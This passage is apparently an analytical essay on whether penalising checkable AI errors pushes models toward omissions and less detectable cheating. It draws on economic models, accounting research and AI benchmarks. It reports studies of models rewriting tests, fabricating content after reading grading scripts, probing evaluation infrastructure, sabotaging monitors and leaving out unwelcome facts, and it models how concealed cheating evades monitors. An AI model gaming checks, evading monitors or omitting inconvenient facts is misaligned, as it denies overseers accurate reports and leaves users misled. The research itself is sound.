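A judge that reads the whole answer and gives it a single grade might avoid this problem. Wang and Huang argue that this would leave even more of the work uncontrolled, because a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. Their argument goes too far. If the grade were the sum of the three qualities in the example, an agent that maximised it would spend a third of its effort on each, which is the best division. The number of scores matters less than whether the score responds to each quality in the right proportion.

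The theorem therefore fits a claim-by-claim checker well, because a summary of a drug trial loses few or no points for leaving out the liver damage. How well the theorem fits a judge that reads the whole summary depends on whether the judge notices the omission.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check (whether the agent used it properly) and that each pair of tools that interacts adds another. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and twenty bring 210. Developers who write two checks per tool would cover 36% of the qualities with ten tools, 19% with twenty and 4% with a hundred.

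Adding tools reduces coverage but doesn't always increase the loss. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the agent achieves 79% of the best possible value with ten tools, 75% with twenty and 83% with a hundred. The result improves at a hundred because checks that cover almost nothing barely distort how the agent divides its effort. Wang and Huang's proof relies on loss rising steadily as coverage falls, which their main proposition doesn't establish.

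Two of the other assumptions affect the size of the effect. The first is that the agent has a fixed amount of effort. Wang and Huang accept that this amount grows over time and require only that it be finite at any moment. But if it grows while the developer adds checks, the unchecked quality may not suffer. In the example, an agent with 1.9 units of effort and two checks puts as much effort into the unchecked quality as an agent with one unit and one check.

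The second is λ. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.8, widening the checks from one quality to two would reduce effort on the last quality only from 28% to 24%, and the work would lose less than 1% of its best possible value whether one quality or two were checked. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they don't report having done so.

Qualities can also improve together. To verify a figure about side effects, an agent may have to open the trial report, where it will also find the liver damage. This overlap corresponds to the negative s in the teaching example. Wang and Huang accept that it weakens the distortion, but they expect some distortion to remain as long as the overlap is imperfect.

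Their distortion index offers a way to predict where the trouble will be. It is the ratio from the proof, effective weight divided by true weight. In the example it is 1 for a checked quality and 0.2 for an unchecked one. A value above 1 means that the reward overvalues the quality, which is how they explain flattery and needlessly long answers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, adapts the idea. The user supplies a list of qualities and some test cases for each, and before training begins, the library flags the qualities that the reward model covers poorly. It can't flag a quality that the user didn't think to list, so it misses omissions that nobody anticipated.

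### From neglect to cheating

In 1989, officials caught a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, giving her geography students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention her cheating in a footnote, but it isn't really an example of their theory, which explains why a teacher might neglect creative writing to drill basic skills.

Wang and Huang's proposition likewise predicts neglect. An agent that puts little effort into completeness will miss important facts, but it should miss welcome and unwelcome ones alike. An agent gaming approval would mostly omit facts that would have lowered its approval. Wang and Huang discuss, only as a conjecture, a more active kind of gaming in which a capable agent makes its own output harder to evaluate.

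Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models cheating directly. An agent in training can work honestly, cheat in a way that a monitor often detects, or cheat in a way that it detects less often. Completing the task earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating that goes undetected. The developer then introduces a penalty that withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Write d for the probability of detecting the more visible cheating, d′ for the less visible kind, and c for the extra cost of the less visible kind. The penalty makes the less visible kind more profitable than the other if

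d − d′ > c.

In words, the difference in detection rates has to exceed the cost of concealment.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of visible cheating and 30% of less visible cheating. Cheating subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff, making the cheating less visible subtracts another 0.05, and honest work on a task the agent can solve subtracts 0.2. The table gives the average payoff of each action.

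| Action | No penalty | Penalty if detected | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Less visible cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Before the penalty, visible cheating earns the highest reward on every task. After it, honest work earns the most on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, but less visible cheating earns the most on unsolvable ones. Less visible cheating also earns the most on any task that the agent thinks has more than a 25% chance of being unsolvable, because honest work then earns less than 0.60 on average. To remove cheating from the unsolvable tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of the less visible kind.

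The change may take a while to appear. Training can only spread behaviour that sometimes occurs, so if the less visible cheating is rare at first, for some time the penalty will seem to have worked. In Hochberg's equations, the delay grows with the logarithm of the initial ratio of more visible to less visible cheating, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 takes three times as long to reverse as 10 to 1.

Hochberg writes about agents that cheat on tasks, so applying his condition to omissions in reports is an inference, but his definitions allow it. He counts cheating as concealed if the monitor detects it less often, "whatever the reason", even if nobody hid anything. A claim-by-claim checker has a fair chance of catching the false sentence "The drug has no serious side effects", but it cannot detect that a summary never mentions side effects. Leaving out a sentence also takes almost no effort, so the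 condition is easily met.

The inference holds only where leaving something out would get about as much approval as the false statement. Saying nothing about side effects may reassure a reader nearly as much as falsely denying them. But an agent that invents a source because it couldn't find one wouldn't get the same approval by leaving the source out.

In Hochberg's model, adding a fine to the lost reward makes less visible cheating even more attractive relative to visible cheating. A large enough fine can still deter both, but only if the monitor flags less visible cheating more often than honest work. With the numbers above, and a monitor that never flags honest work, the fine would have to be more than twice the reward. No fine would be large enough to deter omissions under a claim-by-claim checker, because the checker flags a summary with an omission no more often than a complete one.

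Heavier penalties can also reduce the amount of checking if training shapes the checker as well. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game between a solver, which may misbehave, and an auditor, which loses some reward each time it inspects. At equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour, doubling the difference between the solver's rewards for good behaviour and for caught misbehaviour halves the rate of inspection. The solver misbehaves as often as before, because that rate depends on the auditor's rewards. Training won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium, and Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training. The analysis doesn't apply to a fixed program that checks every answer.

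### Removing the reward, or paying for honesty

Hochberg analyses two alternatives to relying on a penalty. The first is to stop rewarding cheating, even when nobody detects it. If an agent passes its coding tasks by rewriting the tests, the developer can make the test files read-only and score the code on tests the agent never sees. The last column of the table shows that both kinds of cheating then leave the agent worse off, the less visible kind more so. However, developers mostly repair the flaws their monitors find, so repairs may also leave the less visible kinds of cheating in place.

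This solution is harder to apply to omissions. A developer can stop rewarding a summary that leaves out the liver damage only if the grader has some outside standard that reveals the omission.

The second alternative keeps the penalty but also rewards the agent for reporting that it can't complete the task. In the example, this reward has to exceed 0.60, the reward for less visible cheating on an unsolvable task. But an agent might then call solvable tasks unsolvable to get the reward, so the developer checks some of the reports and gives no reward for false ones.

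A developer can check too many reports as well as too few. Suppose an honest report that a task is unsolvable earns a reward of 0.80. If the developer checks half the reports, an agent that thinks there is a 40% chance the task is unsolvable expects only 0.56 from reporting it, which is less than it expects from cheating. Checking exactly a third removes cheating, however likely the agent thinks it is that the task is unsolvable. Checking fewer than a third leads the agent to give up on more tasks that it could probably have solved. To find the right figure, the developer would need to know how much reward undetected cheating earns, which can't be learned from the monitor's own records.

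When Agarwal and colleagues experimented with a solver and no auditor, the solver came to abstain on nearly every problem.

OpenAI is trying something like the second alternative, according to Hochberg. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, it began expanding its graders to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Separately, when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, OpenAI leaves the sample's reward unchanged, because it worries that a penalty would teach models to hide misbehaviour.

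Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these conditions hold in language model training. Like Wang and Huang, he treats the checker's detection rates as fixed, but a person who has learned to be wary of omissions might start asking what is missing.

### Company accounts after 2002

Businesses have gone through a similar change in what their reviewers check. In July 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to make company accounts more reliable.

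Managers can report higher profits in two main ways, which researchers call accrual-based and real earnings management. In the first, they make optimistic accounting estimates, for example about how many customers will pay their bills. In the second, they change how the business runs, for example by cutting research and advertising or by offering deep discounts to bring sales forward. Every line of the accounts may then be accurate, but the company has given up something valuable to improve them. Auditors and regulators are more likely to question an accounting estimate than a decision to advertise less.

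The best-known evidence that managers switched from accrual-based to real earnings management comes from Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*. In the 2007 manuscript, Cohen and colleagues used data on 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. They measured accrual-based management by how far a company's accruals, the gap between its profit and its cash flow, differed from the level expected in its industry. They measured real management with an index built from unusual cash flows, production costs and discretionary spending.

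After the Act, the accrual measure, which averages 11% of a company's assets, was 1.5 percentage points below its long-run trend. The index of real management was 0.041 above trend. Both shifts are statistically significant but modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

The pattern is clearer among companies that only just reached a target, which had the most reason to manage their earnings.

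| Companies that narrowly matched or beat | Accruals before the Act | Accruals after | Real index before | Real index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's income | 0.048 | 0.029 | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Analysts' forecasts | 0.032 | 0.024 | −0.087 | −0.034 |

In both groups, profit-raising accruals fell and real earnings management rose. This explanation fits a 2005 survey of managers that Cohen and colleagues quote, in which 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

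The timing fits less well, because the index of real management was already 0.033 above trend in 2000 and 2001, before the Act, so most of its rise can't be a response to the new law. Cohen and colleagues are also careful about attributing the changes after 2002 to the Act, because the scandals had made investors, auditors and managers more cautious at the same time.

Later research has had mixed results. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some research design choices. It also found that the tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the Act, although the theory predicts that it would be stronger.

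*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (2021) covers 1996 to 2018 and contradicts the switch. It finds that real earnings management fell after the new regulations and stayed lower, while accrual-based management fell at first and later returned to its old level. The difference from earlier studies may come from five extra variables describing each company's performance and strategy. Without them, unusual spending cuts and the overall index of real management rise after the regulations, as in those studies. The extra variables may correct an error in the usual measures, or they may remove some of the earnings management the researchers were trying to detect.

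## The view that gaming does not gather there

Accounting researchers still disagree about whether managers switched to other ways of manipulating earnings when auditors began watching one more closely, and AI systems may not switch either. Exploiting flaws in a checker can be easier than gaming what it doesn't check. Omissions can also be pointless if readers are suspicious of missing information, and a model that learns to be honest where a checker can enforce it may stay honest elsewhere. Any of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

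### Flawed checks are easy targets

An agent can get the full reward for a task by rewriting a failing test so that it passes. Leaving an awkward fact out of its report only preserves the reward it would have lost by including that fact, and doesn't make broken code pass. Even where an omission could earn the same reward, an agent in Hochberg's model has little reason to switch to it if the monitor also misses most visible cheating.

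In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, an agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The grading script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read the script and then made up a summary of the missing article. In two other settings, one of the tests for a programming problem expects a wrong output, so only faulty code can pass every test.

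Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. To find the source of the gaming, they also compared four pairs of openly available models, each before and after reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length. The later model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training had relied heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, so gaming grew most in the kind of work that programs check. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

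Two of the eight settings measure gaming by omission. In one, a customer service bot has to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and the researchers measured how much more often it hid a colleague's recommendation of a better email assistant than a similar recommendation of a better assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. Neither setting is among the three with the highest average rates of gaming. This only weakly supports the idea that gaming is concentrated around the checks, because a difference between two omission rates isn't comparable with a count of faked test results.

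These models date from 2025, but newer ones still exploit checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. In some tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network while following rules about what it may do. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined had sometimes tried to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the LLM monitor that identified the attempts may have missed some. It found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and thinks training methods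 matter a good deal.

The range is much wider in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this share ranged across 20 models from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts shortcuts unrelated to tests. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

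Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but it doesn't always get them to work honestly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat on a security benchmark. The strictest instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the infrastructure around the test. This is a kind of displacement, but both methods exploit the evaluation itself, and an auditor could see both in the records of the runs.

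The best reply is that these rates were measured before developers had fully policed checkable errors, and the question is what happens afterwards. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs can still win approval easily by cheating, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it couldn't. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, is much closer to a model whose checkable errors have been fully policed. If gaming gathers in what checkers miss, Astra should omit or distort more than it would have without the penalties that made it cheat less. A cheating benchmark can't settle this, because it doesn't count omissions in finished reports.

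Defenders of the argument can answer that developers may never meet the condition. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce cheating, but also that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks. In one audit the survey cites, Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. If every new task brings new exploitable tests, models may keep gaming the tests as well as what the tests leave out.

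How far this answer applies depends on the kind of work. A coding agent can often read, edit or work around the tests that will judge it. A model that summarizes a drug trial usually has no access to the program that later checks its claims, and false statements about the trial are fairly easy to catch. Developers could therefore come close to meeting the condition for written summaries long before they do for software.

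### When readers treat silence as bad news

Milgrom's work with Holmstrom on teachers and contractors predicts that people will neglect what nobody measures. But earlier, in 1981, he and Sanford Grossman had separately proved a result that gives some hope about omissions. In their models, a sender has evidence about quality and can withhold it, but can't lie about it because the reader can verify whatever the sender discloses.

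Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally likely, and the sender always wants the reader's estimate to be as high as possible. If every sender stayed silent, the reader would estimate 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing their evidence. Once they do, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, so the reader lowers the estimate to 2. Senders with a 3 then do better by showing their evidence too, and the process continues until the reader takes silence to mean 1.

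| Senders who are silent | How the reader rates silence | Senders who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Only the worst result, 1, stays hidden, and hiding it achieves nothing because the reader correctly infers it from the silence. A model that summarised a drug trial for such a reader would gain nothing by leaving out the liver damage, since the reader would see no figures on side effects and assume the worst.

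The result requires that senders cannot lie, and a claim-by-claim checker comes close to enforcing that by catching false statements. Without the checker, a sender with a 1 could claim a 5. So if readers are wary enough, penalising false statements should make reports more complete, which is the opposite of displacement.

The reader also has to know that the sender has the evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when this is uncertain. Keep the same five levels, but suppose there is a 50% chance that the sender has no evidence and therefore can't disclose anything. Silence now has an innocent explanation, and senders with a 1 or a 2 can hide behind it. Half of all senders have no evidence, with an average quality of 3. Another 20% have evidence of a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5. The reader's best estimate after silence is

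(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5)/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 2.6.

A sender with a 3 still does better by disclosing, but one with a 2 does better by keeping quiet. Repeating the calculation with other probabilities shows that a little doubt is enough for some senders to do better by keeping quiet.

| Chance that the sender has no evidence | Results that stay hidden | How the reader rates silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 |
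| 10% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1 and 2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.6 |

In this example, senders start to hide a 2 once the chance of having no evidence passes one in six. The reader's estimate of 2.6 is still right on average for senders who stay silent, but it is about 1.6 points too high for a sender hiding a 1 and about 0.4 points too low for one who has no evidence.

An AI system that omits the liver damage may never have opened the document that mentions it, so a wary reader can't be sure that silence means bad news. Records of what the system read would remove some of this doubt by showing whether it opened the document, though they can't show whether it recognised the damage as important.

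The reader must also notice that something is missing. The email assistant's user doesn't know that a colleague recommended a replacement, so they can't notice that the recommendation was left out. A company that reads its customer service ratings may not realise that the angriest customers never received the link. Long reports have a similar problem, because no report can mention everything and a reader can't treat every missing fact as bad news. A hospital's list of what each comparison must contain helps because leaving out a listed item creates a visible blank.

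Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with people in a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders gained by withholding bad news because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

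Jin and colleagues found this shortage of scepticism where receivers got no repeated feedback. Users of AI systems usually get none either, since a successful omission leaves them believing the report was complete. Staff who compare answers for a developer could get feedback if somebody later told them what was missing. This matters for training because, if they treat silence as neutral, a model that leaves out bad news will win more comparisons than one that reports it.

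The theorem is therefore more useful for describing what a good reviewer would achieve than for predicting what ordinary readers do. It works best when a reviewer knows what evidence the system had, has a short list of things to expect, and has learned from earlier omissions. Few people who ask a chatbot for a summary meet these conditions.

### Whether honesty spreads

The remaining argument is that training which penalises false statements often enough may make the model more honest in general, including about things no checker covers. Omissions and misleading framing would then also become rarer.

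However, a model could learn to be honest only about things that a checker is likely to look up. As long as every training task is checkable, this model would earn exactly the same reward as one that is honest everywhere. Finding out which habit training produces requires experiments.

Some evidence suggests that honesty learned in simple cases can carry over to more serious ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports training models on simple examples of mistakes or wrongdoing followed by honest confessions. The results suggest that this may also make models more willing to admit to hidden objectives that researchers had given them.

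The paper gives reasons for caution. The researchers placed the hidden objectives in the model's instructions and told it firmly not to reveal them, so a model that confessed might have become more honest or just worse at following instructions. The results could also differ for an objective acquired through training, since a model might pursue it without being able to put it into words. It is also easier to get a model to admit something when asked than to volunteer it. A reader who doesn't know that a drug trial found liver damage may never ask the question that would lead the model to disclose it.

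*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests that scientists made to AI agents, shows that models of similar ability can differ in honesty. Its assessments flagged overclaiming in 6.4% of cases for the best model and 68.2% for the worst. GPT-5.6 Luna had a rate of 9.7%, while Claude Opus 5, with an almost identical overall score, had 32.6%. The two lowest rates came from the same family of models. *K-Bench* concludes that developers can train for honesty, but it can't tie the differences to any particular training choice. The differences also don't show that honesty transfers to work that can't be checked, because overclaiming is partly checkable. For example, a reviewer can compare what an agent said about a file with the file itself.

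In a more direct experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026, *Honesty Is a Race*) trained small language models on tasks in which a program could verify one answer but not the other. In the coding version, the model sees a Python function and has to call it correct or buggy. To call it buggy, the model must also supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. No number of tests can prove a function correct in general, so the model gets a fixed reward for answering "correct", and the answer is not checked. The model therefore gets the same reward when it bluffs by calling a buggy function correct.

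Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a working counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty pays better if

pr/b > 1.

One of the coding models started with a p of 0.735. If r is 1, the ratio is about 1.2 when b is 0.6, which favors honesty, but falls to about 0.8 when b is 0.9, which favors bluffing.

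Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics problems on which the model could answer "I don't know". No run that started above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Runs that started below 1 did collapse, unless the model became good enough at the checkable answer in time.

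This exception is the best evidence in the experiment that checking can help with what it doesn't cover. The experiment compared ordinary training with a "lottery" that rewarded the honest verdict at random, whether or not the model's supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was the same in both at the start. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, all four runs with the real checker drifted towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. Only the real checker rewarded better evidence, so as the model improved at producing it, honesty came to bring more reward than bluffing.

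The order of training mattered too. On the harder puzzles, they first trained a model with a scheme that rewarded only answers with valid proof, then switched to one that rewarded unproven claims as well. At least 67% of its verdicts on the relevant puzzles stayed honest in all three runs. When they used the second scheme from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was no higher than 47% after 160 steps. The honesty looks like a habit that outlasted the strict checks, but it also now earned more reward, because the first stage had raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, enough to push the ratio from 0.92 to about 1.07.

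Two other results suggest that these models mostly followed the reward. When the reward for a working counterexample was very high, with a ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of all correct functions buggy, so the spread of that verdict did not reflect greater honesty. And after honesty collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity, fitted before the training, could still recover the right answer, even though the model had learned to report something else.

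The experiment used small models giving one-word verdicts, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to a large model writing a report. It still shows that penalising false claims while rewarding reassuring reports that nobody can check gives a model conflicting incentives, which a general appeal to honesty overlooks.

There is also evidence that bad habits spread. Rogero describes experiments at Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit their training tasks also became more likely to deceive, interfere with monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The good behaviour was limited to situations similar to those in which it had been approved, as a critic of the honesty argument would expect.

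Cheating can carry over to new problems even without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The agents were reacting to what they had just read, so the result is better evidence of how they infer what is acceptable than of lasting changes from training.

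Current models also aren't reliably honest about their own cheating. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to break the rules, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But it is fairly easy to be honest when an investigator asks directly about prohibited actions, and a model writing a report isn't asked what it left out.

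Which habits spread from gaming a task may depend on what a model learns about gaming, as well as on how often developers punish it. Rogero reports that Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is allowed. The model can then exploit the task without disobeying anyone, and it is less likely to become dishonest in other ways. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and others have found gaps in the protection, so Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

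## The view that omissions and framing can be made checkable

If honesty doesn't reliably spread from what developers check to what they don't, developers can try to check more. Supporters of this approach think so much goes unchecked mainly because checkers are given the wrong questions. "Is anything missing from this summary?" doesn't specify what a program should look for, but "Does this summary mention liver damage?" is as easy to check as any other claim. With a list of such specific questions, a checker could catch omissions, and only what the list omits would go unchecked.

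Researchers can test this by removing a fact from a text themselves and seeing whether a checker notices.

### Finding a gap with the original to hand

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on an easy version of finding omissions. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. The score was F1, which combines the share of listed lines that were missing with the share of missing lines that the model listed. The best of 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

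When Fu and colleagues removed lines from poems, the three models they tried scored between 30% and 74% on the missing lines. The same models scored about 99.5% when the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, so comparing two long documents wasn't the difficulty.

They suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. A deleted line leaves nothing in the copy for the model to attend to. Putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, as we would expect if attention were the cause. But the placeholder also marks where the missing line was, which would help whatever the cause.

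The models date from 2025 or earlier, and an ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line, so the scores matter less than the contrast between insertions and omissions. Checking a summary is also harder, because a good summary leaves out most of its source and the checker has to tell which of the missing facts matter.

### Five hundred notes with one known error

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. The usual automated check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the draft and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges detect missing facts. They work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they found to work.

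To be certain that a fact was missing, they needed notes that were complete to begin with. Public collections of practice consultations come with notes written by clinicians, but these turned out to be poor answer keys. When models audited 98 of them, every note differed from its own transcript in some material way, with an average of 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other. (Nobody confirmed these counts by hand, so they may be too high.) Fox and colleagues therefore built their own test notes:

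1. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note must contain, with a quotation to support each one. Other model calls checked the list for unsupported or trivial items.
2. Models repaired the existing note until it matched the list. This became the clean note.
3. For most of the pairs with a missing fact, the researchers mapped every place where the clean note stated each fact, then removed one fact.
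4. Models from two different families checked that the removal had worked and that the note still read naturally.

The first step worked well on consultations that the researchers had written themselves. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Removing a fact was harder, because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the final check.

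The result was 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The main tests used 495 of them. The copy lacked a fact in 293 of these pairs and contained an added or altered fact in 202. The missing fact was critical in 151 pairs, supporting in 103 and peripheral in 39, so not all 293 are omissions in the strict sense.

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, gives a judge one point for each pair where it scores the flawed note below its clean copy and half a point for a tie. These points are averaged over all pairs, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice nobody has a clean copy to compare with, so they also measured how often a judge flagged a single note with a missing fact and how often it flagged a clean one.

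They tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, missing facts | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
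|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
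| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did much better on added or altered facts (0.79 to 0.94) than on missing ones (0.50 to 0.63). None was usable on single notes. The two designs that flagged at least 40% of the notes with a missing fact also flagged about 32% of the clean notes.

The pairs with added or altered facts were built in an earlier round, which could in principle explain part of the difference. But when Fox and colleagues kept only the newly built pairs with missing facts, the best judge's gap widened slightly.

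The judge was a GPT-family model that was not allowed to reason before answering, a setting chosen to match the budgets of companies that run such checks. A Gemini-family model did better. When asked once for a score covering completeness, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with a missing fact and only 2.1% of the clean ones. The number of omissions caught therefore depends a good deal on the model. But like the GPT-family model, the Gemini-family model was much better at judging added or altered facts than missing ones, with paired scores of 0.96 and 0.68.

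### Why asking differently did not help much

None of the three choices in the table made a large difference. Asking about completeness and asking for a score each raised paired discrimination on missing facts by 0.05 on average, and asking eight times raised it by 0.04.

Rewording the instructions helped a little more in one case. Composo used a faithfulness judge with an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, but adding one to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. False alarms didn't increase, though the judge was already flagging 12.1% of clean notes.

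Fox and colleagues then used GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model review the errors and propose a rewrite, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. For the best of the eight judges, the winning prompt raised the score by 0.004 on consultations GEPA had not used. For a checker that looks up facts one at a time, the winning prompt raised the score by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lowered it by 2.3 points on 47 new ones.

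These failures are weaker evidence about prompts than they seem. In an early run, GEPA produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript first and then check the note for each. But Fox and colleagues tested every candidate prompt without giving the judge room to reason, so it could hardly follow that instruction. When they later ran the same prompt with a reasoning budget, its paired score on missing facts rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

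Extra reasoning doesn't fully explain why listing facts improves the results. A plain request for a completeness score also reached 0.67 with the larger reasoning budget, but a version of the fact-listing method that checked each fact without extended reasoning reached 0.79 on the same notes.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues also built the listing procedure into a pipeline. One model, which is not given the note, lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 of them. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate items and grades the rest by importance. A third checks whether the note contains each remaining fact. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

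A list alone isn't enough. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination only from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.79, so the list accounted for roughly a third of the improvement.

How the pipeline combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with a missing fact contained 92.9%. One fact in 38 is only 2.6% of the list, so losing one barely changes the average, even if it is a drug allergy. In a test on 151 pairs, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of those with a missing fact. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same 2.1% false-alarm rate.

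The table compares the pipeline with the best of the eight judges and with GEPA's fact-listing prompt on all 495 pairs. The prompt flags any note that scores below the maximum of 10, and its results are majority votes over three runs.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Notes missing a critical fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | – | 6.5% |
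| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Fact-listing prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

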